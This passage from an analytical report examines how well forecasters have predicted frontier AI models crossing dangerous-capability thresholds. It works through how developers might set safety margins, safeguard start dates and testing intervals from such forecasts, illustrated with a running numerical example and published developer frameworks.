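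"Cannot rule out" means that the threshold is within the range of abilities the model might plausibly have, while "has reached" means that nearly all of that range is above the threshold. Poor tests widen this range, so a developer who relies on them will stop being able to rule out a crossing long before it happens and will be unable to confirm one until long afterwards.

The running example shows how far apart the probabilities can be. The gap is 6 points, and the next model's jump averages 3.9 points with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the developer issues a warning if the measured score is no more than two standard errors below the threshold, and declares a crossing only if it is at least two standard errors above. The chances for the next model are as follows.

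| Standard error of the tests | "Cannot rule out" | Actual crossing | "Has reached" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 70% | 24% | 4% |
| 1 point | 48% | 24% | 10% |

The model's ability is the same in both rows, but better tests make a warning less likely and a confirmed crossing more likely. They also make a warning more informative, since about half of the models that trigger a warning in the second row have crossed the threshold, compared with about a third in the first.

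With a standard error of 2 points, capability has to rise by 8 points between the two announcements, which takes about six months at 15.5 points a year. OpenAI needed only 25 days because it gathered better evidence about the same model instead of waiting for a more capable one. A forecast of the time between a warning and a finding therefore depends more on the developer's testing plans than on the pace of AI progress.

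News reports can confuse the two events. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* first reported that OpenAI had assessed the model's capabilities as "critical", then explained that the company "couldn't rule out" that level. A forecasting question that closed on 31 August would have resolved yes if it was about whether OpenAI would issue a warning, and no if it was about whether OpenAI would declare a crossing. If it was about whether any OpenAI model had the ability by then, the answer was probably yes, but nobody outside the company could have confirmed it on that date.

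## How past forecasts of threshold crossings turned out

Few published forecasts name both a dangerous capability and a date. Most of those whose dates have passed are about test scores or company announcements. Models usually achieved high scores earlier than forecasters expected, but some well-known forecasts predicted dates that were too early. Biology experts also overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory.

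### Virology questions and laboratory work

Fifty-seven expert virologists helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems (AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*). Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The typical forecast was too late by about five years or more. Most respondents expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched a top-performing team by April 2025, within months of the survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy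 of safeguards*).

The error mattered for planning. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Most of the experts thought AI was years away from doing so.

A second study found an error in the other direction. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

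| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in the first group and about four in the second. With so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for the second group's success rate runs from about 1% to 13%. The trial therefore rules out the 27% that the median forecaster expected, but not a modest benefit from the models. Whether models help non-experts with laboratory work is still an open question, because AISI has found that they do.

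Using the VCT alone to forecast when models would cross OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which concerns help for novices, would probably have given too early a date. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that the success rate with language models would be 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had just learned that they had been too optimistic about the models and may have overcorrected.

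### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The closest thing to a public test of threshold forecasts is AI Digest's survey about 2025, which included a question on whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned under the 2023 version of its framework. The survey had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

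| Change in risk level | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The Brier score in the last column is a standard measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as a crossing by the next generation. It equals (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

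(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it.

The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Most of that error comes from the biology question. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help. They may have been partly right about the capability but wrong about the announcement, because OpenAI made it as a precaution. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

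Three outcomes are far too few to show whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. If the three probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three events would still happen 12% of the time. If the events were as closely linked as those probabilities allow, all three would happen 30% of the time.

Telling a good forecast from a slightly worse one takes a very long record. In the running example, the next model's chance of crossing was 24% with a known threshold and 34% with an uncertain one. If 24% is correct, its expected Brier score is only 0.01 better than that of the 34% forecast, while the difference on any single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.085. It would take outcomes from about 290 independent model generations for the average advantage to be twice its standard error.

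Crossings are not independent either, since one new training method can carry several models over several thresholds. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty crossings are worth about three, and no number of crossings is worth more than 3.3.

### Benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more known outcomes. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to forecast these scores. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was about 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were best calibrated, while superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress most. Machine-learning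 researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

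By 2025 this bias had shrunk, at least among people who follow AI closely. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, on a scale where 1 is a human expert baseline. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. The table shows the other four benchmarks. Its last two columns convert the gains into odds, so that gains at high and low scores are easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise in odds | Actual rise in odds |
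|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 3.0 times | 8.5 times |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4.6 times | 8.2 times |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |

The starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified include o3's results, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. About a third of the forecasters had answered before the announcement, so they started from lower scores.

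Forecasters underestimated progress most on Cybench, the test closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI suggests that some failed to extrapolate the existing trend, and that others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, reasoning that developers would optimise for the test and that scores would quickly approach its ceiling of roughly 90%.

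### Forecasts of time horizons

In 2026 forecasts of time horizons were again too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who are asked for new forecasts every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the organisers asked for predictions of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey began was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median prediction of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so almost all of the expected growth had occurred with more than seven months of the year left.

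The same panel's median dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the general public. Faisal (2026) reports on METR's November update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and cites a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon also grew at that pace after Mythos Preview, it passed eight hours around September 2026, about two years before the superforecasters' median date and four years before the experts'.

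Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, was too low in January 2026 and probably too high in March. In January, her median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. According to Faisal's report, the best models had reached about a working week in November. If that means 40 hours, growth at the reported pace would bring the horizon to roughly 50 hours by the end of December, about twice her January median and half the 100 hours in her March guess.

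Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter put the best actual score at 75%, and it had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. Another commenter read the scenario's steeper curve as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Nearly four months later, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

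ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 plausible. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month, and no model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later. The post treated very fast progress as one possibility, so this is a weaker miss than a wrong median.

Some forecasters who overestimated progress on one benchmark still did well overall. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. Each did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress, but all three did well on Cybench.

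### Scoring a wait that has not ended

A forecaster who gives a date for a crossing may have to wait years for a result. Leaving out thresholds that no model has crossed yet makes forecasters who expect early crossings look better than they are. The logarithmic score avoids this by using every threshold. With F(t) again standing for the probability of a crossing by time t, the score for a crossing between tests at times L and R is

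−ln(F(R) − F(L))

If no crossing has happened by time c, the score is

−ln(1 − F(c))

Lower scores are better. As with the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe, provided that the test and scoring dates do not depend on when the crossing happens.

Two hypothetical forecasters each assume a constant monthly chance of crossing a threshold. One expects an average wait of two years, and the other expects six. They forecast three thresholds, and their forecasts are scored after three years.

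| Outcome | Two-year forecaster | Six-year forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed between 6 and 12 months | 1.76 | 2.61 |
| Crossed between 18 and 24 months | 2.26 | 2.78 |
| Not crossed after three years | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 5.52 | 5.89 |

The two-year forecaster is slightly ahead, since the outcomes are 1.4 times as likely under that forecast. Without the uncrossed threshold, the ratio would be 3.9. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence heavily, and a forecaster who gave no chance to what happened gets an infinite penalty. A less severe method is to compute a Brier score for each month up to the scoring date, using the forecast probability that a model will have crossed by then, and average the scores.

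Even these scores depend on a test that can detect the crossing. METR warned about measurements above 16 hours, so its tasks at the time could not have shown whether a model had reached Cotra's 24 hours. METR also skips some releases and needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so it can record a crossing late or attribute it to a later model.

Forecasts also come due at different times, which distorts any interim count of their errors. Respondents surveyed by Williams, Righetti and colleagues expected most of the capabilities they considered to arrive between 2030 and 2040. By 2026, such a forecast can be shown to be too late but not too early. *AI 2027* named dates only months ahead, so readers could soon see where it had been too early. The current record therefore probably exaggerates how often long-range forecasts are too late, but this bias does not account for a five-year miss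 on the VCT.

### Backtests on ordinary levels

Because so few outcomes are known for dangerous thresholds, a forecaster can test a method on ordinary benchmark levels that models have already passed. In a backtest, the forecaster uses only the data available at an earlier date to predict when models will reach a level, then scores the prediction against what happened. Farmer and Lafond ran this kind of backtest with 6,391 forecasts of technology costs.

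A backtest on AI progress has much less data than it appears to. Epoch AI's 13 record scores run from 136.6 to 162.5, a range that contains 26 whole-number levels. Models passed those levels in only 12 jumps, so there are at most 12 different crossing dates. The 6-point jump to o1 alone crossed about six levels. Testing at every half point would double the number of forecasts but add almost no information. Using several benchmarks also helps less than it seems to, because the same models set the records on most of them.

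Hindsight can also enter a backtest unnoticed. Someone who designs a method in 2026 knows that reasoning models arrived in 2024 and may allow for a trend break that few people expected. The index scores also rely partly on benchmarks that did not exist at the earlier date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which concerns language models that make forecasts, calls the general problem foreknowledge bias. The problem is especially severe for these models because their training data may include the outcome. The paper also points out that if no one recorded human predictions at the time, nobody can collect them later for comparison.

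*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted a line between general capability scores and METR's time horizons. The line explained 97.7% of the variation among 14 reasoning models, but Donahue had fitted it to those same models, so this was not a backtest. Donahue also predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview and published the prediction a month before METR's measurement. This was a real test, but METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it added the model, so the result can't show whether the prediction was good or much too low.

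Fithian used cross-validation to compare ways of estimating time horizons, fitting each method to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. This is a stronger check than fit alone, but it tests how well a method measures existing models. A forecast of the next model also has to stay accurate if the trend changes.

The most serious weakness is that a dangerous threshold, unlike an ordinary level, has no exact position on the scale. In the running example, a backtest could check the 24% chance of gaining 6 points, but not the 34%, which includes uncertainty about where the threshold lies. A method could predict every index score correctly and still be wrong by years about when models will cross the threshold for helping novices in biology.

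*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording each forecaster's accuracy. Collecting forecasts in advance avoids the hindsight problem, and including questions about trials with human participants, such as Active Site's, would test the link between scores and danger.

### Trends and expert judgement

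Extrapolating the recent trend has predicted test scores better than expert judgement has. The expert panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours implied that the 80% horizon would double about every seven months, although METR had measured a doubling time of about four months for the 50% horizon since 2024. Doubling every four months from the panel's starting point of 1.5 hours would have given about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Doubling every four months from there gives 40 hours a year later, which matches Faisal's "work week", while doubling every seven months gives 16.

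That comparison makes trend extrapolation look slightly better than it was, because in January nobody could be sure whether to use the four-month or the seven-month rate, and choosing between them took judgement. Cotra knew about both and stayed close to the slower one. *AI 2027* also extrapolated, but it assumed that growth would keep speeding up, and its curve ended up above the measurements.

Judgement matters more in forecasting what people can do with a model. Naam calculated that by late 2026 the *AI 2027* scenario implied 80% horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. Part of that gap comes from the scenario's assumed pace and part from the difference between tests and real work. Extrapolating test scores can't correct for that difference.

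Superforecasters made the largest underestimates in Steinhardt's contest but the most accurate forecasts of the laboratory trial. They may tend to expect less change than enthusiasts do, which would make their forecasts worse when scores are growing exponentially and better when a predicted effect fails to appear. Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy trial, and the record contains no comparable result for hacking. On present evidence, it makes sense to forecast scores from recent trends and to have a mixed group of superforecasters and specialists estimate which score corresponds to a threshold.

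### Developers' forecasts of their own models

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would reach High capability in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in that field. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey had put the chance of this happening in 2025 at only 30%. In August 2026 OpenAI cited the 2025 episode when it warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it confirmed that capability 25 days later.

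These successes are hard to score. The June warning had no probability and no deadline, so a crossing at almost any later time would have matched it. Outsiders also cannot know how often OpenAI considered a warning and decided against it. Those decisions matter because a company that warned before every release would never miss a crossing, but its warnings would not help anyone predict which release would cross.

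Developers know much more than outside forecasters because they can test checkpoints during training and know how much computing power the next model will use. Suppose a developer in the running example can predict the next jump with a standard error of 1 point, while outsiders' standard error is the full 3 points. Even if both are perfectly calibrated, the developer's expected Brier score is 0.06 and the outsiders' is 0.18. A better score may therefore reflect access to information more than skill.

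Developers can also change the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* uses the term performative prediction for tasks in which a forecast affects what happens. A developer that expects a crossing may postpone a training run, which makes the forecast look wrong, or apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which an outsider may count as a crossing. Developers also decide when to test, what to announce and how to word the threshold. On a fourth question about risk levels, forecasters in the AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025, and the question never resolved.

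## Setting safety margins, evaluation dates and deadlines from a forecast

Under Measure 1.1, point 2(c), of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to forecast when their models will cross risk thresholds. For each systemic risk that a developer has divided into tiers of increasing danger, it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", but the developer must justify them and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The wording covers unreleased models as well as released ones.

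Developers may also use forecasts they produce together. In March 2026 a taskforce of the code's signatories discussed producing pooled forecasts twice a year. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) lists monitoring after release, responses to unsafe competitors, and copyright as subjects of the taskforce's July meeting, but not forecasts. A pooled forecast would mainly help governments prepare for the first time any developer crosses a threshold. Twice a year is too seldom for a developer close to a threshold. In the running example, the best model gains an average of 7.75 points in six months, more than the 6-point gap.

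### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no timeline estimates, but it is a public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains for the EU code, so regulators may have seen estimates that the public has not. Anthropic requires its regular risk reports to include plans for monitoring future risks, but not a date for the next threshold crossing, though it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. The risk management section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how the company would respond to faster progress, but not when it expects a model to reach the next level.

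METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, leaves blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the waiting time. In the running example, the formula for continuous progress gives 1.9, 3.9 and 8.3 months. If the faster rate of 28.8 points a year has a 30% probability, they become 1.6, 3.2 and 7.4 months. Both sets of figures assume that the developer knows exactly where the threshold lies, and the developer would have to state that assumption in a justification that meets the code's standard.

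Developers have published more about when they test and how much room they leave below a threshold.

| Framework | When assessments happen | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before deployment, with optional lighter tests after an update or a suspected change in risk | Treats a model as over the threshold if it cannot rule that out |
| Google | Before a new model's first external release, with a check for large gains after each later round of post-training | An alert level below each threshold |
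| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Written arguments about risk, with no set distance |
| METR's template | Lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute and at other stages, with a full assessment before release | An allowance for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail |

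Of the three company policies, only Google's links the safety margin to the pace of progress. Its alert levels are meant to flag that a model may reach a threshold before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up so much that the margin is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or move the alert level. This is sensible, but the policy gives no method for choosing the size of the margin. The jump distribution from the running example can be used to choose it.

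### A margin from the next jump

A safety margin is the distance below a threshold at which a developer starts to act as if a model had reached it. It should be wide enough that the next model is unlikely to jump across it, which makes it a high quantile of the next jump. If jumps follow a normal distribution with mean mΔ and standard deviation s, then

margin = mΔ + z × s

where z is 1.645 for 95% coverage. With a spread of 3 points and a new generation every quarter, the margin is 8.8 points at the slower rate of 15.5 points a year. A developer whose best model is further than that from the threshold has less than a 5% chance of crossing with the next one. The gap in the running example is 6 points, so this developer should already be acting.

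At the faster rate of 28.8 points a year, the margin grows to 12.1 points. The 3.3-point increase is the extra progress expected in one quarter. A developer that gives the faster rate a 30% probability needs a margin of 10.5 points. Weighting the two margins by their probabilities would give only 9.8, which is too small because about four fifths of the risk at a 10.5-point margin comes from the faster rate.

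A one-time step, such as Claude Mythos Preview's, shrinks the gap but doesn't change the margin. Until results from later models show whether a surprising jump was a one-time step or a lasting change of pace, a developer can use the smaller gap with the 10.5-point margin.

Errors in the threshold's position, the current score and the rate widen the margin further. With the standard errors used earlier, the margin is 12.8 points at the slower rate and 16.1 at the faster one. If better evidence about where the threshold lies halves its standard error from 4 points to 2, the margin at the slower rate falls to 10.7 points, which gives the developer about seven more weeks of normal progress before it has to act.

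The shape of the jump distribution barely affects the margin at 95% coverage but affects it a great deal at higher coverage. The table gives the margin in points at the slower rate for the same three distributions.

| Coverage | Normal | Gamma | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.8 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| 99.9% | 13.1 | 19.8 | 21.6 |

A developer that claimed its margin would hold 999 times in 1,000 would be relying mostly on its choice of curve, and Epoch AI's 12 jumps are not enough to determine which curve is right.

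These margins cover a single generation. If safeguards take longer than that to build, several models may arrive first, and the margin has to cover k jumps:

margin = k × mΔ + z × s × √k

For safeguards that take six months, k is 2 and the 95% margin is 14.7 points at the slower rate and 21.4 at the faster one. A trend break therefore increases the required margin more for developers with long lead times, because they have to allow for the extra progress in every quarter they spend building safeguards.

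### When to start on the safeguards

Why 95% and not 80% or 99%? The answer depends on what it costs to start too early and too late.

Suppose the safeguards take six months and the developer decides each quarter whether to begin. Starting now instead of next quarter makes them ready three months sooner. This helps only if a model crosses the threshold within the next six months, in which case the developer spends three fewer months with a model that it cannot protect properly or cannot release. If the crossing comes later, safeguards begun next quarter would have been ready in time.

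Let C be the cost of starting a quarter early, L the loss that those three months avoid, and p the chance of a crossing within the lead time. Starting now is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, or

p > C/L

C includes only the added burden of starting the safeguards early, because the developer will probably need them eventually. Examples are taking staff off other work and redoing parts of the design when more is known about the model. An early start also has benefits. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 partly because it expected to keep refining them and wanted to begin that process. L likewise includes only the harm or delay that an earlier start would prevent.

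Suppose C is $4 million. At a threshold like OpenAI's High, being late mostly delays the launch. If a three-month delay costs $40 million, the developer should start once the chance of a crossing within six months exceeds 10%. At a threshold like Critical, where safeguards are due during development, being late could mean halting development or leaving a very dangerous model open to theft. If that would cost $400 million, the cutoff is 1%. The table shows how small the gap has to be before the developer should start.

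| Rate of progress | Cutoff of 10% | Cutoff of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year | 13.2 points | 17.6 points |
| 28.8 points a year | 19.8 points | 24.3 points |

A developer with a gap of 19 points and a cutoff of 10% would expect to wait about four and a half months before starting to prepare, at the slower rate. If the rate has risen to 28.8, the chance of a crossing within six months rises from 0.4% to 14%, and the developer should start now. A one-time step of 5.8 points, as large as Mythos Preview's, would cut the gap to 13.2 and also mean starting now. With a 30% probability on the faster rate and no step, the chance of a crossing within six months is 4.5%. The developer could then still wait to prepare for the High threshold, but should start preparing for Critical.

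By the same rule, safeguards should be ready by the date when the cumulative chance of a crossing reaches C/L. With a 10% cutoff, that date is the 10th percentile in METR's template, which is 1.9 months away in the running example. A developer that planned for the median date instead would have its safeguards ready too late half the time.

One threshold can have more than one deadline. In METR's template, a developer needs strong security against theft before it develops a model that reaches the example tier for cyberattacks. Identity checks on users and monitoring for misuse are not needed until external release. The safeguards also have different lead times, so it makes sense to calculate a separate start date for each.

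The calculation assumes that the developer knows which safeguards it will build. Google writes that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate which ones will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is a fair reason to leave the details open, but a developer that postpones most of the design until the crossing will still need most of the lead time after it, however good its forecast was. Stelling and colleagues want developers to specify safeguards in advance because dangerous abilities could arrive unexpectedly.

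A developer can also follow the rule and still start too late. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, if a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other measures such as more precise tests. L should include the losses from such a hold, but a developer that expects to break its promise to stop will leave them out and start later.

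### How often to test

Over a three-month testing interval, the expected gain is 3.9 points at the slower rate and 7.2 at the faster one. Developers that want the same protection at both rates should therefore fix the gain they can tolerate between tests and adjust the test dates to the rate of progress.

For a developer that improves its model continuously, capability after t years has risen by mt on average, with a spread of v√t. To keep the chance that the model is above the threshold at the next test to 5%, it should choose the t that solves

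mt + 1.645 × v√t = gap

With v at 6 points, as in the running example, the longest intervals are as follows.

| Gap | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 8.9 months | 5.5 months |
| 8.8 points | 3.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 6 points | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |

The middle row again shows the 95% margin. A developer that tests every three months with a buffer of 8.8 points can respond to the faster rate by testing every two months, or by keeping its schedule and widening the buffer to 12.1 points. These are the two responses that Google's policy allows. If the faster rate has only a 30% probability, testing every 2.4 months is enough.

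Tests can also be too frequent. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that the extra time had allowed better elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the running example, that change would raise the buffer needed for 95% coverage from 8.8 points to 14.7. The longer interval can be worthwhile far from a threshold, where the developer has room for the larger buffer and weak elicitation is the bigger danger, but it is not worthwhile close to one.

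Combining quick and thorough tests avoids some of this conflict. European Commission rules require a full assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests throughout its life, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. These can depend on time, training compute, stages of development, or access to users and tools. A quick test has a larger error, so its result needs a wider margin, but it only has to show when a thorough test is due.

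METR's template schedules a light test each time effective compute doubles, so tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with effective compute growing 81-fold a year, up from a baseline of ninefold. Under METR's schedule, tests would come every 3.8 months at the baseline rate and every 1.9 months at the doubled rate. If a developer instead tested every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the baseline rate and ninefold at the doubled rate.

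Compute triggers miss gains that come after training, such as better scaffolding. METR therefore adds triggers for new tools, wider access inside the company and unexpected benchmark results. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one may overlook three successive gains of 2 points that together would close the gap in the running example. Google avoids this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment.

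The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in a technical report that the right timing also depends on planned increases in model size and on whether the developer can reverse a deployment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after a bad result, but nobody can recall published weights. The last test before an open release therefore has to allow for everything users might later add to the model.

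The safety margin must cover the testing interval as well as the lead time, because the gap may shrink past the margin the day after a test and the developer won't know until the next one. If tests are three months apart and safeguards take six months to prepare, the margin has to cover nine months of progress. The 95% margin is then 20.2 points at the slower rate and 30.1 at the faster one. Epoch AI's record rose by only 25.9 points between September 2024 and June 2026, so at that pace a 30-point margin would have required the developer to act more than 21 months before the threshold was reached. Building reusable safeguards in advance would shorten the lead time and may be cheaper than acting so early.

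### Objections to acting on forecasts

**False alarms.** A developer that starts work on safeguards at a 10% chance of crossing within the lead time will see no crossing in that time in nine cases out of ten. The rule already accounts for this, since it counts C whether or not a crossing follows. In most of these cases, the safeguards will still be needed later. At the slower rate, a developer that starts with a gap of 13.2 points will cross about a year later on average, so its safeguards would be ready roughly six months early.

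Using safeguards too early does more harm than building them too early. Filters block some legitimate biologists and security researchers, and pauses like those during Astra's development delay useful work. The cutoff for activating safeguards should therefore require stronger evidence than the cutoff for building them. Google's procedure partly allows for this, because Google first examines the model more closely after an alert. If the model turns out to be far from the threshold and the risk is acceptable, Google may simply move the alert level.

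A numerical safety margin can look more precise than it is. Anthropic's first policy required a "6x scaling buffer", meant to leave room for further scaling before a model reached a threshold. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions. A margin of 8.8 points could mislead people in the same way if they forget the assumptions behind it.

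This is a good argument against publishing one number, but a weaker one against forecasting. Any decision to start or wait implies a view about the chance of a crossing, even if the developer refuses to state it. Anthropic similarly wrote that quantitative predictions may become necessary in future. Publishing a range is more honest than publishing one number. In the running example, reasonable assumptions give 95% margins from 8 to 16 points, so a developer whose gap is 6 points should act under all of them. If the gap is 12 points, the decision depends on the assumptions, and the range at least shows which one matters.

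**Moving the threshold.** A developer that dislikes a forecast can change it by moving the threshold. In the running example, raising the threshold by 4 points would cut the next model's chance of crossing from 24% to 2%, with no change to the model.

Developers can change a threshold before a forecast about it resolves, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated AI research. Until early 2026, the company's next level was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that level and the next one up with a single threshold based on the higher of the two, which left anyone who had forecast when a model would cross the lower level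 without an official answer. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company also dropped its commitment to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic explained the rewrite openly, arguing in part that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's reviewers disliked the loss of the pause commitment, but came to think that admitting real constraints was better than keeping promises the company would not follow. They may be right about the policy, but a forecaster should still score forecasts against the old threshold after the developer abandons it. The EU code makes this easier by requiring a version number and an explanation for every change to a framework.

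**Convenient forecasts.** Developers can also get the forecast they want by choosing their assumptions, without changing the threshold. With a gap of 8 points, the next model has an 8% chance of crossing at the slower rate of progress and a 39% chance at the faster one. A developer with a one-quarter lead time and a cutoff of 10% could put off its safeguards by quoting the 8% figure. It would take many years of scoring the developer's past forecasts to expose a modest bias. Committing to a method before the latest test results arrive and having outsiders make a second forecast are better protections.

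The developer's estimate of L is harder to check. A company does not bear the full loss from a catastrophe that its model helps to cause. If it counts only a tenth of the loss in the Critical example, its cutoff rises from 1% to 10%. The company then waits until the gap is 13.2 points instead of 17.6, a delay of more than three months at the slower rate. Regulators therefore have a reason to set the cutoff, or at least to ask developers to report it.

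Regulators would need staff to check the answers. When the code came out in 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They recommended a technical foresight unit. Forecasts about competitors also need checking, since some frameworks let a developer change its approach when a rival deploys an unsafe model. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the taskforce's July meeting that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

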